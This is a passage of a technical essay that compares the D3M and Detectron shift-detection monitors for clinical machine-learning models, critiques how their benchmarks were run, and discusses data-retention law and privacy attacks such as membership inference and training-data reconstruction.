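| | 50 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 0.96 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

At face value, the disagreement variant beats D3M in six of the nine rows, and the entropy variant beats it in eight. Both monitors do far better than chance, which is difficult on CIFAR-10.1. With batches of 50 photographs, black-box shift detection, the relative Mahalanobis distance and the domain classifier raised an alarm on only 4% to 12% of the shifted batches, about what a test at the 5% level would do if it could not detect the shift.

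Retraining alone does not make a monitor sensitive. Ginsberg and colleagues tried Projection Norm, which also trains a new model on each batch. It detected 39% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches when each held 50 photographs, and needed batches of about 500 to detect nearly all of them.

A simpler alternative to D3M is a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained from different random starting points. The test compares the entropy of their averaged predictions on old and new inputs, so after training the operator needs to keep only the networks and the entropies for the old inputs. On CIFAR-10.1, the ensemble detected 33%, 52% and 68% of batches at the three sizes, about as many as D3M. On Camelyon17, it did much worse with small batches, detecting 14% of batches of ten, compared with 89% for D3M.

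### Spreads and batch sizes

The spreads in the table measure different things. For Detectron, they are standard errors over 100 test batches and show how precisely those batches determine the rate. They leave out any differences between training runs, because Ginsberg and colleagues trained one base model per dataset for these tests. For D3M, the spreads are standard deviations across ten runs, each with its own training and calibration. Dividing by $\sqrt{10}$ converts them to standard errors of the average, so the 0.33 for 50 heart patients becomes 0.10.

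But a hospital installs only one monitor, so for D3M the larger number is the one that matters. Because no detection rate can be above 1, an average of 0.69 with a standard deviation of 0.33 means that at least one of the ten runs must have detected fewer than 40% of the failing batches. With 20 patients, the average was 0.25, but at least one run must have detected more than half of the failing batches.

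Nguyen and colleagues report that the maximum disagreement rate is typically 30% to 50% on unshifted data and often 5 to 10 percentage points higher under a deteriorating shift. Results are noisy at small batch sizes because that difference amounts to at most one patient in a batch of ten, compared with 10 to 20 patients in a batch of 200.

D3M does much better with larger batches. With 100 inputs, it detected 93% of the heart-disease batches, 91% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches and all of the Camelyon17 batches. With 200, it detected 99%, 99% and 100% respectively. The standard deviations fell from 0.10 for heart disease and 0.11 for CIFAR-10.1 at 100 inputs to 0.01 or less at 200.

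The heart-disease result at these sizes is less impressive for two reasons. First, the dataset has 920 patients, and Ginsberg and colleagues used 597 as source data, which leaves 323 in the shifted part. Batches of 200 drawn from those 323 share many patients, so 100 batches are far from 100 independent tests. Second, other monitors also do well at these sizes. In Ginsberg and colleagues' experiments on the same data, the domain classifier caught up with Detectron at 40 patients, and the deep ensemble, black-box shift detection and the Mahalanobis distance caught up at 100.

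Whether a hospital can wait for 200 patients depends on its size. The seven hospitals in Nguyen and colleagues' mortality data had a total of about 18,000 patients in the first half of 2018, or 100 a day. Together they would fill a batch of 200 in two days, but the average hospital would need two weeks on its own.

### Problems with the comparison

Nguyen and colleagues' results table compares D3M with Detectron and six other monitors. All 63 figures for these seven monitors match the ones Ginsberg and colleagues published earlier, including the spreads. New experiments would not reproduce them so exactly, so these must be the old results. Ginsberg and colleagues tested at the 5% significance level, so Nguyen and colleagues' statement that they used 10% in all experiments can only be true of D3M's row.

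A 10% level makes detection easier because it lowers the alarm threshold. We can estimate the effect by assuming that Detectron's disagreement rate follows a bell curve of the same width on shifted and unshifted batches. The 5% threshold is then 1.64 standard deviations above the unshifted average, and the 10% threshold is 1.28 above it. With the lower threshold, Detectron's detection rate for ten heart patients would rise from 0.24 to about 0.37, practically the same as D3M's 0.38. Its rate would rise from 0.37 to about 0.51 for ten CIFAR-10.1 photographs, well above D3M's 0.40, and from 0.96 to about 0.98 for 50 Camelyon17 images, against D3M's 0.99. The correction therefore removes nearly all of D3M's lead in the three rows where it beats the disagreement variant.

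This is only an approximation. An exact correction would require applying the 10% threshold to Detectron's disagreement rate on every test batch.

The omission of Detectron's entropy variant is easier to correct, because Ginsberg and colleagues report its results. Nguyen and colleagues quote only Detectron's disagreement variant, which is more similar to D3M, although they quote the entropy version of the deep ensemble. A hospital choosing between D3M and Detectron should compare D3M with the entropy variant, which Ginsberg and colleagues recommend. The two differ most on heart disease, where the entropy variant detected 88% of batches of 20 at the stricter level and D3M detected 25%.

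#### Which runs count

Nguyen and colleagues averaged results only from D3M runs with a false positive rate below 10% on unshifted data not used for training or calibration. They repeated the whole procedure with new random seeds until they had ten such runs, and they don't report how many they discarded.

This filter would discard a perfectly calibrated run more often than not. With a true false positive rate of exactly 10%, such a run would raise fewer than ten false alarms in a check with 100 unshifted batches only 45% of the time. The tied values described earlier increase the false positive rate further in small batches.

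The filter probably doesn't inflate D3M's detection rates. A run with too low a threshold raises alarms on almost everything, shifted or not, so discarding it lowers the average detection rate. The filter also means that D3M's real false positive rate was probably somewhat below 10%, so the correction above for the significance level may favor Detectron too much. Because of the filter, readers can't work out from the published numbers how often D3M's training and calibration produce a monitor that exceeds its own limit on false alarms.

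If a hospital applies the same check before launch and retrains until a run passes, the passing score is partly due to luck, and the monitor's actual false positive rate is probably higher than measured. The hospital would need to check the chosen run again on other unshifted data.

#### Tuning on the failures

The choice of settings is a more serious problem. For each batch size, Nguyen and colleagues searched for settings that gave a consistently low false positive rate on unshifted data and the highest detection rate under the deteriorating shift. Measuring that detection rate requires data on which the model is known to fail. They mention no separate shifted dataset for this step, so they may have chosen the settings using the same data as the final test.

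A hospital can't tune a monitor on a failure that hasn't happened yet. It could tune on an artificial or past shift, but the best settings for that shift may not suit the next failure. D3M's detection rates are therefore closer to what the monitor can achieve with well-chosen settings than to what an operator should expect.

The size of this effect is unknown, but Nguyen and colleagues concede that D3M is sensitive to its settings, as their temperature experiment showed. They also chose different settings for different datasets. For example, the weight on the penalty that preserves the spread of the logits is ten times as high for heart disease as for CIFAR.

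Detectron has settings too, such as how long to train the working copies. Ginsberg and colleagues let an operator tune the training on either shifted or unshifted data. They chose the number of training images for Camelyon17 based on accuracy on source data, which a hospital can also do.

#### Different base models

The two monitors were tested on different models. Ginsberg and colleagues' CIFAR model fell from 87% accuracy to 77% on the new photographs, while Nguyen and colleagues' model fell from 70% to 57%. On Camelyon17, Ginsberg and colleagues' model fell from 93% to 81% and Nguyen and colleagues' model from 94% to 89%. For heart disease, Detectron monitored boosted trees and D3M monitored a neural network.

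It isn't clear which monitor the difference in base models favours. D3M did almost as well as Detectron on Camelyon17, where it had a smaller decline to detect, but mostly did worse on CIFAR, where the decline was larger. The base model also affects the monitor directly, because Detectron's working copies start from it and D3M's draws come from its last layer. The published results therefore don't show whether a monitor did better because it is a better monitor or because its base model's failure was easier to detect.

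For batches of up to 50, the evidence still favours Detectron, especially its entropy variant, which usually detects more at half the permitted false alarm rate. The size of Detectron's advantage under equal conditions is unknown.

### The hospital study

The base model gets worse in all three datasets, so they cannot be used to test whether a monitor ignores harmless changes. A monitor that always raised an alarm would score 1.00 in every row.

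Nguyen and colleagues' study used mortality data from GEMINI, a Canadian research database of general medicine patients, with records covering over 200,000 people. The monitors tested batches of 200. A batch of that size contains about eight deaths, so even a hospital that knew every outcome could only roughly estimate the model's performance from one batch.

The first test used the half-yearly shift from 2018 to 2021. Nguyen and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random patient who dies a higher risk score than a random patient who survives. AUROC hardly declined, although the patients and their treatment changed, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic. D3M raised fewer alarms than the deep-kernel test and the relative Mahalanobis distance, which respond to any change in the data, and it raised few overall.

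In the second test, which used the age-group shift, the share of patients over 85 rose from zero to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points, and AUROC fell clearly. D3M raised alarms, but so did all the other monitors, including those that respond to any change. So only the half-yearly test shows an advantage for D3M over ordinary shift detection. In discussing these results, Nguyen and colleagues don't say how Detectron did.

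The half-yearly result is the best evidence that D3M can avoid raising an alarm when a shift is harmless, and it comes from real changes over several years. The result is plausible for a monitor that mostly tracks the base model's confidence, because a change in the patients that doesn't affect that confidence should not trigger an alarm.

However, the harmless shift was gradual and the harmful one was extreme, so a monitor that was simply less sensitive to every kind of change would also have ignored the first and detected the second. Ruling out this explanation would require both a large harmless shift, such as a sudden influx of patients whom the model handles well, and a small harmful one. D3M reliably detects CIFAR-10.1, a small harmful shift, with 200 photographs, but no test of D3M includes a large harmless shift with the same base model.

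A steady AUROC also doesn't prove that the shift was harmless, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. If a vaccine halved everybody's risk of death, their ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but the model would predict twice the true risk. In these data, the share of patients who died was 4.50% in the first half of 2020 and 2.95% in the second half of 2021. A hospital that uses the model's risk scores to decide who needs intensive care would want to check the scores themselves as well as their order.

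The study's main text gives a significance level of 10%, but the captions of the hospital charts give 5%. This discrepancy matters for judging how low D3M's false positive rate was. An appendix also swaps the two tests, calling the half-yearly shift deteriorating and the age shift harmless. The swap is probably a slip, because the performance figures support the main text.

### A fair test

A fair comparison would give D3M and Detectron the same base model. It would have to be a neural network with D3M's special last layer, since Detectron can monitor such a network too. The comparison should include both variants of Detectron, a deep ensemble, and a plain test of the base model's confidence, to show whether the more elaborate methods improve detection enough to justify their complexity.

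All monitors would use the same significance level, and the testers would measure each one's actual false positive rate on new unshifted batches. Better still, they could publish the true positive rate at every threshold, so that readers could compare the monitors at whatever false positive rate they can tolerate.

Developers would tune each monitor on the same data, none of it from the final test. This is easy with Camelyon17, which has a fourth hospital whose images also differ from the source data, so developers could choose the settings there and test on the fifth. They should also test each monitor without using any shifted data for tuning, because most hospitals have none before launch.

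The test would count every run, including those with too many false alarms, and the spreads would cover the same sources of variation for each monitor. It would include harmless shifts of various sizes, with labels to confirm that the shifts had not degraded the model's accuracy or risk scores. Having another group run the test would help, because the two papers share an author, Rahul Krishnan of the University of Toronto.

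The test should also include newer methods. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for two-class classifiers on tabular data. The heart-disease and mortality tasks both fit that description. The method estimates the model's performance instead of only raising an alarm, so the testers could compare its estimate directly with the true decline.

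D3M's standard deviation on batches of 50 heart patients is 0.33, so bringing the standard error of the average down to 0.03 would take about 120 runs, and ten would not be enough. Nguyen and colleagues trained and calibrated D3M on those data in less than five minutes, so 120 runs would take up to about ten hours.

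## What has to be stored, and the rules on keeping it

Detectron's advantage on small batches comes from training on the source data, so its operator must keep those data available for as long as the monitor runs. D3M needs them only before launch. The table shows when each monitor needs each item.

| | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled source data | Every calibration and every test | Once, to train the network and its last layer |
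| Labelled validation data | Every calibration and every test | Once, while developing the model |
| Held-out inputs, without labels | Every calibration | Every calibration |
| Base model | Every calibration and every test | Every calibration and every test, with its special last layer |
| Threshold | Every test | Every test |
| New inputs | Until the test ends | Until the test ends |
| Working copies | Until the test ends | None |

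So D3M is source-free only when it runs its tests. Somebody has to keep the held-out set, though not necessarily at the hospital, in case the monitor needs recalibrating. Keeping all 1,000 reference values instead of only the threshold helps a little, because the operator can then change the significance level from 10% to 5% without using any patient data.

### How much space it takes

The sizes below are for uncompressed data, with three bytes per pixel (one per colour) and four bytes per number in a table or network. The counts of images, patients and features come from Nguyen and colleagues, except the 358 heart-disease patients, who are the training patients in Detectron's experiment.

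| Item | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 images | 327,680 × 96 × 96 × 3 bytes | 9.1 GB |
| Hospital-mortality training table | 72,316 × 900 × 4 bytes | 260 MB |
| CIFAR-10 training images | 50,000 × 32 × 32 × 3 bytes | 154 MB |
| Heart-disease training table | 358 × 9 × 4 bytes | 13 KB |
| Network for Camelyon17 (ResNet34) | about 21 million × 4 bytes | 85 MB |
| Network for hospital mortality | about 170,000 × 4 bytes | 0.7 MB |
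| D3M's reference values | 1,000 × 4 bytes | 4 KB |

Any device that runs the base model has to store the network, whichever monitor it uses. D3M adds only the reference values and the variances in its last layer, which for Camelyon17 are about 1,000 numbers, or 4 KB. Detectron adds the source data, which take up about 100 times as much space as the network for Camelyon17 and several hundred times as much for hospital mortality.

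The datasets Nguyen and colleagues use are too small to support their argument that a small device may lack room for the training data. The largest is 9.1 GB, which fits on a cheap memory card, and the heart-disease table is smaller than most e-mails. A source dataset of 100 million images of the same size would take 2.8 TB, and the argument would then hold for most small devices.

### Who holds the records

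For patient records, custody matters much more than storage space. The hospital table is only 260 MB, but it holds the age, sex, diagnosis codes, laboratory results and vital signs of 72,316 people. Detectron also needs the labels, which record whether each patient died.

Suppose a company trains the mortality model on one group of hospitals and sells it to 40 others. If each customer runs Detectron on its own machines, the company has to send out 40 copies of the table. Together they take up about 10 GB, which costs almost nothing to store. But there are now 40 places where a thief or a careless employee could get at the records, and none of those hospitals ever treated the patients. With D3M, the company would send each customer only the network and a few kilobytes of settings and reference values. (A network can itself reveal something about its training data, so this reduces the exposure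 without ending it.)

The difference is much smaller for a hospital that trained the model on its own patients' records. It has to keep those records for patient care anyway, so with Detectron it would be using data it already holds for a new purpose, and perhaps storing a second copy in another system. The storage argument for D3M is therefore stronger for models that hospitals buy than for models they build themselves.

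### What the GDPR allows

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers information about any living person whom somebody could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. A record with codes in place of names is still covered if someone can link the codes to people. The Toronto hospitals are in Canada, but a hospital in Paris with a similar table would have to follow the GDPR for every row except those about patients who have died, which the GDPR leaves to national law.

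The GDPR's principles don't mention model monitoring, so a hospital has to apply the general rules. Under purpose limitation, it must collect data for specified purposes and may not later use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Patients gave their blood for treatment, and checking a model is a different purpose. Unless the patients consent or a suitable law covers the new use, the hospital has to weigh how closely the purposes are linked, how it collected the data, how sensitive they are, how the new use could affect the patients, and what safeguards it has, such as encryption. Monitoring does fairly well on most of these. It is closely linked to care, and an alarm about this week's batch has no direct effect on people whose records are in the training set. But health data are sensitive, which counts against it. The hospital also has to tell patients about the new purpose before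 using their data for it.

Data minimisation limits the hospital to the data it needs for the purpose. *Principles of Data Protection*, guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, allows processing only where an organisation could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. The GDPR also requires organisations to build in such principles when they choose how to process data, taking account of the state of the art and the cost.

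This makes the detection results legally relevant. If D3M detects failures well enough for a hospital's needs, it is hard to argue that keeping 72,316 records for Detectron is necessary. Judging by the published benchmarks, D3M seems good enough for a hospital that can collect batches of 200. A hospital that must detect a failure within 20 patients has a better case for using Detectron, which detected far more of the heart-disease batches of that size than D3M did.

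The storage limitation principle lets a hospital keep data in identifiable form for as long as the purpose requires, with no maximum number of years. The hospital must tell patients either how long it will keep the data or the criteria that determine the period. One such criterion would be how long the model is in use, but keeping the data indefinitely would be much harder to defend.

Health data need a further justification, because the GDPR prohibits their use unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, but patients can withdraw it. Another covers managing health care systems, provided there is a basis in law or a contract with a health professional and the people handling the data are bound by professional secrecy. A third covers ensuring high standards of quality and safety for health care and medical devices. It fits monitoring well, but depends on an EU or national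 law with specific safeguards. Member states may also add conditions for the use of health data.

Research and statistics have a separate exception, also based on EU or national law, and organisations may store data for longer if they use them solely for these purposes. Under the GDPR's preamble, a hospital's monitoring would count as statistics only if the results are aggregate and nobody uses them to support decisions about a particular person. One alarm for a batch of 50 patients looks like an aggregate result. But Detectron also produces a list of the patients on whom its working copies disagreed with the base model. A doctor could sensibly use that list to decide whom to re-examine, but the hospital could then no longer call its monitoring statistics. Under the preamble, organisations should also check first whether data that don't identify anyone would be enough.

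Finally, patients can ask for erasure, for example when the data are no longer needed, or when they withdraw their consent and no other legal ground remains. Exceptions cover legal obligations, public health and research that erasure would seriously impair. Deleting one row of 72,316 would hardly affect Detectron. Finding every copy is harder, because the organisation has to tell everyone who received the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The company with 40 customers would have to contact all of them.

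### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on how each system performs throughout its life. The systems must also log events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

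These duties concern the system's operation and don't require anyone to keep training data where the model is deployed. But they may still lead a hospital with a source-free monitor to accumulate patient data. If the logs include the model's inputs and 100 patients arrive each day, six months of logs hold about 18,000 records, or 66 MB, which is a quarter of the size of the training table.

Most of this is not yet in force. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. The post-market monitoring duty is in a separate chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define these systems are among those postponed. According to a summary by the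 law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and was to take effect three days later.

The amendment also dropped a planned binding template for monitoring plans. Instead, the European Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Until then, providers must judge for themselves whether a monitor like D3M or Detectron is enough.

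Systems already on the market before the new dates don't have to meet the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. This gives Detectron a small advantage for older models, because D3M needs a new last layer, which might count as a significant change.

The amendment explicitly permits the use of sensitive data for one purpose, detecting and correcting bias. This permission used to cover only providers of high-risk systems, but now also covers providers of other AI systems and the organisations that use them. An organisation may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the task. It must control and document access, let no other party see the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

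A hospital could rely on this permission to keep a record of patients' ethnicity while it checks whether the model fails more often for one group. The hospital couldn't use the permission to justify keeping a permanent training set for weekly Detectron tests, because a general fall in accuracy is not bias. A company also couldn't use it to send records to its customers. Apart from this permission and one for supervised test environments, the AI Act doesn't change the GDPR's rules, so a duty to monitor doesn't by itself create a right to keep training data.

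### American health records

In the United States, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) sets the main rules for health records. A hospital may use its patients' records without their consent for "health care operations", which include assessing and improving quality. Checking whether a mortality model still works is plausibly one of these operations. The hospital must use only the minimum information necessary, but the Privacy Rule sets no date by which it must delete medical records. Unlike the GDPR, the Privacy Rule continues to protect records after a patient's death, for 50 years.

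Transfers are more restricted. One hospital may disclose identifiable records for another's quality work only if both have, or once had, a relationship with the patient. The 40 customers in the example never treated the source patients, so they couldn't receive the identifiable table on this basis. Under an agreement about its use, they could receive a "limited data set", which leaves out names and other direct identifiers. It may still contain dates and diagnoses, so it could be enough to run Detectron.

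### Does indefinite access break the law?

Nguyen and colleagues write that continuous or even indefinite access to sensitive training data "might violate certain regulations" on privacy. They don't name a regulation, and they cite an article about predictive privacy rather than a law.

Storing identifiable patient records without an end date conflicts with the GDPR's storage limitation, unless the exception for research and statistics applies. A hospital can lawfully keep access to the records while the model is in use if it has a valid legal basis, shows that it needs the data and protects them. In the US, a hospital does not violate HIPAA's Privacy Rule merely by keeping its own patients' records indefinitely for quality checks. No privacy law prevents anyone from storing CIFAR-10's images of airplanes and dogs.

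The law doesn't rule out Detectron, but a hospital that uses it must justify and document keeping patient data that D3M doesn't need for its tests.

### Reasons to keep the source data

Even with D3M, there are good reasons to keep the source data after launch. One reason is that responding to an alarm may require it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest retraining the model or auditing its performance more deeply, and retraining usually requires the old data as well as new labels.

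Somebody also has to find out what caused the alarm. Naveed and colleagues found that people still do much of the investigating and responding, and note that a fault can begin in the data pipeline and reach a working model unnoticed. For example, a laboratory might switch its creatinine results from milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre, which multiplies every value by about 88. Anyone who compares the new values with the source data will see this at once, whereas D3M's alarm alone gives only one disagreement rate for the whole batch.

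Bias checks need source data too. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a model only on photographs of light-skinned celebrities, and Detectron quickly raised an alarm when they switched to photographs of people with darker skin. To explain such an alarm, an investigator has to know who was in the training set. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that hospitals might respond by not using the model for the missing group, who could then receive worse care. They also warn that an alarm does not replace collecting more diverse data.

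The last reason to keep training data is accountability. Under the GDPR, an organisation has to be able to demonstrate that it followed its data protection principles, and it may refuse a request to erase data that it needs for a legal claim. If a patient's family sues over a prediction, the developers may want to show what the model learned from and whether the labels were correct, which they can't do if they deleted the training set.

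None of this requires weekly access to the data or storing them where the model is deployed. The developers can keep them in an encrypted archive that a few people open a few times a year. D3M works with such an archive, while Detectron needs regular access. This is an advantage for D3M, but a smaller one than keeping no sensitive data at all would be.

### Compromises

An operator who wants to delete most of the data could keep a small held-out set. In the hospital study, the validation data cover 17,208 patients and take up 62 MB. A random tenth would take up 6 MB, and if it is used for calibration, the operator could also delete the column that shows who died.

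Such a set is much less useful for checking bias, which requires outcomes. At a death rate of 3.6%, a tenth of the validation data contains about 62 deaths. A minority making up 5% of patients would include 86 people and about three deaths, too few to tell whether the model misses deaths more often in that group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that, for small groups, standard fairness measures often show violations that are only noise. Ferrara proposes calculating the smallest disparity detectable in a group of a given size, which an operator could do before deciding how much to delete.

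Detectron could also work with less source data. The ten training batches that were enough in the CIFAR runtime experiment contained at most 4,120 source images, or 13 MB instead of 154 MB. But those images were fresh random draws from the full training set. If an operator kept the same 4,120 images for every test, the working copies might learn to agree with the base model on those but disagree on other ordinary images. The check on validation data should catch some of this, and calibration with the same images would raise the threshold to match, but the effect on detection would need testing.

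Summary statistics take even less space. Histograms with 20 bars for each of the 900 features take up 72 KB in total. They would show the change of units in the creatinine results, but not an unusual combination of values, such as young patients with signs of heart damage, and Detectron can't train on them. Histograms may still count as personal data if a bar contains a single recognisable patient, such as the only 104-year-old.

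The remaining option is to run Detectron where the source data are already stored. A hospital that runs the test on 200 patients a week would send the developers 720 KB each week and get back a yes or a no. The source data would stay in place, but the hospital would send out the records of about 10,000 new patients a year. If the developers run the tests on the hospital's behalf, the GDPR requires a contract that binds them to follow the hospital's documented instructions and to delete or return the records when the service ends. The hospital would also depend on the developers to keep the service running, whereas it could run D3M by itself.

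## What each kind of monitor can reveal about people

Deleting the source records removes one way that patient information can leak. A trained network can still retain traces of the people whose records it learned from, and a monitor's results can reveal information about the people whose data it has just tested.

Two groups of people are at risk. Source patients are those in the source data, such as the 72,316 people in the hospital-mortality training table. New patients are those whose records arrive after launch. Information about either group can leak through stored records, a model's parameters or outputs, or the monitor's reports.

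| What could escape | Who could see it | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source patients: stored records | Staff with access to the monitor's storage, or a thief | All source records, with outcomes | None at the hospital, but whoever recalibrates holds the held-out inputs |
| Source patients: parameters and outputs | Anyone who can copy or query the model | Base model, and working copies until deletion | Base model, including the variances in its last layer |
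| Source patients: reports | Staff who run the monitor | Threshold | Threshold or all 1,000 reference values |
| New patients: stored records | The hospital's own staff, or a thief | The batch until the test ends, and any logs | The batch until the test ends, and any logs |
| New patients: parameters | Anyone who can read the monitor's machine during a test | Working copies until deletion | Nothing, because the parameters stay fixed |
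| New patients: reports | Staff who receive alarms, and perhaps the developers | Alarm, disagreement rate and list of disputed patients | Alarm and disagreement rate |

D3M has a clear privacy advantage where the risk comes from source patients' stored records or from traces of new patients in parameters. It has almost no advantage for traces of source patients in the base model, because the hospital needs that model whichever monitor it chooses.

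### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. This can expose private information even though the attacker already has the record. If everyone in a training set had cancer, or stayed in a particular psychiatric hospital, finding that a person's record was in it reveals that they did too.

The attack works because networks tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (Abascal, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a well-known version, the likelihood ratio attack, for comparison. The attacker trains many imitations of the target, called shadow models, about half of them with the person's record and half without. The attacker then converts each shadow model's confidence $p$ for that record to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$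 and fits one bell curve to the values from each half.

Suppose the converted confidence averages 4 for shadow models trained on the record and 2 for those trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the target model gives 3.9, that value is about six times as likely for a model trained on the record as for one trained without it.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk, because an attack that identifies a few people with near certainty does harm even if it fails on everyone else. Researchers therefore report the share of members an attack finds while misclassifying only 1% of non-members as members. At that level, the likelihood ratio attack found 22.9% of members for networks trained on CIFAR-100 and 60.1% for networks trained on Tiny ImageNet.

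An accusation is more likely to be correct when a larger share of the candidates are members. About half were members in these experiments, so at the CIFAR-100 rate an attacker who tested 1,000 candidates would make about 115 correct accusations and five false ones. If only ten of the 1,000 were members, about two accusations would be correct and ten false.

Inference becomes stronger when the attacker can see a model's weights, gradients or internal activations as well as its answers, according to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026). *LeakBoost* (Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) probes a network's internal layers and passes the result to existing attacks, which then find substantially more members of the training set at low false positive rates. The gains are largest for attacks that use gradients.

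*ImpMIA* (2025) describes an attack that needs only the weights and a larger pool of records that includes the training data. It also reports that most leading attacks assume the attacker knows how the developers trained the model, and do significantly worse without that knowledge.

A hospital that runs either monitor on its own machines also stores the base model's weights there. Anyone who breaks in is better placed to learn about people in the training data than someone who can only send queries to a remote prediction service. D3M also stores the variances of its last layer, which the developers fitted to the source data. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether the variances make an attack easier.

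### Reconstruction

A reconstruction attack aims to recover the records themselves. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, did this for photographs using only a classifier's parameters. They relied on a theorem about certain two-class networks that classify every training example correctly. If training goes on long enough, the direction of the parameters $\theta$ approaches a weighted sum with one term per training example:

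$$\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x_i).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the network's output, $y_i$ is $1$ or $-1$ depending on the class, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta\Phi$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the output for example $x_i$. The weight $\lambda_i$ is zero unless the example lies on the margin, among those the network classifies least decisively. The attacker knows $\theta$ and searches for images $x_i$ and weights $\lambda_i$ that make the equation hold.

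Haim and colleagues trained one network on 500 CIFAR images to tell animals from vehicles, and another on 500 images of handwritten digits to tell odd from even. From each network they recovered dozens of training images that were slightly noisy but easy to recognise. The networks were useful classifiers, with test accuracies of 77.6% and 88.0% respectively.

So far, the attack has worked only under limited conditions. Reconstruction was harder with larger training sets and with convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. The best results required unusually small starting weights and very long training.

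The animal classifier has about 4.1 million parameters, and its 500 training images contain 1.5 million numbers, so an attacker has more equations than unknowns. D3M's hospital-mortality network has only about 170,000 parameters, while its training table has 65 million numbers, so the equation can't determine the whole table. It might still reveal something about a few patients on the margin. A small table is less safe. The 358 heart-disease patients, with nine measurements each, come to only 3,222 numbers, fewer than many small networks have parameters.

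### Reusing part of a network

Owners who add D3M to an existing network by replacing its last layer may hope that this also hides the people behind the old predictions. Abascal and colleagues tested nearly the same arrangement, although not for monitoring.

The TMI attack tries to identify members of a network's original training dataset after the network has been adapted to a second dataset. In the experiments, the last layer of each trained network was replaced, and only the new layer was trained on the second dataset. The attacker queries the finished model, which may have no label for images from the first dataset, and looks at all its output probabilities. For example, networks that had trained on a certain picture of a dugong, a marine mammal, later gave higher probabilities to "elephant" and "platypus" for that picture, but not to "scissors". The attacker trains 128 shadow models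 through both stages, then trains a small classifier to recognise such patterns.

The table gives the share of first-stage members that TMI found at a 1% false positive rate.

| First dataset | Second dataset | Members found |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 with broader labels | 16.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 8.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Caltech 101, photographs of objects | 41.5% |

A new last layer therefore hid some members but left many exposed. Training the older layers further helped more. When Abascal and colleagues also updated most of the network on Caltech 101, the share of members exposed fell from 41.5% to 20.6%. When they retrained every layer to recognise pet breeds, it fell to 2.6%, still above the 1% expected from guessing.

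The attacker in these tests knows a lot, including the network's design and training method, and has access to similar data. Abascal and colleagues tested images and text, not tables of hospital data. A mortality model that outputs a single probability also gives an attacker less information than a list of 101. So the percentages don't carry over to D3M, but they show that source data can still matter once nobody at the hospital holds them.

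Devalapally, Jain and colleagues (2026) found a different kind of trace in source-free adaptation, which can pass on knowledge of source classes missing from the new data. They adapted image classifiers to new, unlabelled collections from which they had removed three of the source classes, then tested the adapted models on images of those classes in the new style. The models should have failed if adaptation had passed on only what the new data required. Instead, models adapted with a leading method correctly classified 90.1% of such images on a set of office objects, 58.1% on household objects and 38.7% on a larger mixed set. For abnormalities in chest X-rays, a much harder task, the figure was 16.0%. Models whose source training had never included the missing classes scored zero.

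This shows that knowledge about classes survives, not that anyone can identify a patient. But a class can itself be sensitive. Devalapally and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to diagnose both mental and physical conditions and then moves to a hospital whose rules forbid the use of mental-health data. Their method generates artificial examples of the forbidden classes and trains the model to stop recognising them while it adapts. This reduced accuracy on the missing household classes to zero and lowered accuracy on the others by less than one point. D3M doesn't change the model after launch, so all class knowledge stays in its base model.

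Wu, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Adaptation without Model Transferring*, go further and conclude that the source model should never leave its owner. In their scheme, the owner releases only predicted labels, without confidences, for images from an unrelated public collection, and the recipient trains a separate model from those labels. On household objects, that model reached 66.3% accuracy, versus 71.2% for a method that shares the source model. A hospital that receives only labels can't run D3M, which needs the spread of the logits, so the owner would have to run the monitor.

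### Averages can identify people

Several monitors keep means and covariances instead of records because these summary statistics seem safe. Whether they are safe depends mostly on how many people's data each statistic combines.

Abascal and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which someone publishes the average of $n$ people's records, each with $d$ independent measurements scaled to a variance of 1. An attacker who knows the population average $\mu$ and one person's record $c$ computes

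$$z=(\bar x-\mu)\cdot(c-\mu),$$

which is large if the published average $\bar x$ leans in the same direction as the person. For someone outside the group, $z$ averages zero. For a member it averages $d/n$, because that person's own record is part of $\bar x$. The difference is $\sqrt{d/n}$ standard deviations, so it grows with the number of measurements and shrinks with the number of people.

With the hospital figures, their formula gives the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, where 50% is guessing. With 900 measurements and all 72,316 training patients, the chance is 53%. It rises to 70% if an operator keeps only a tenth of the validation set (about 1,720 patients) and publishes its averages, and to over 99% for a deployment batch of 50.

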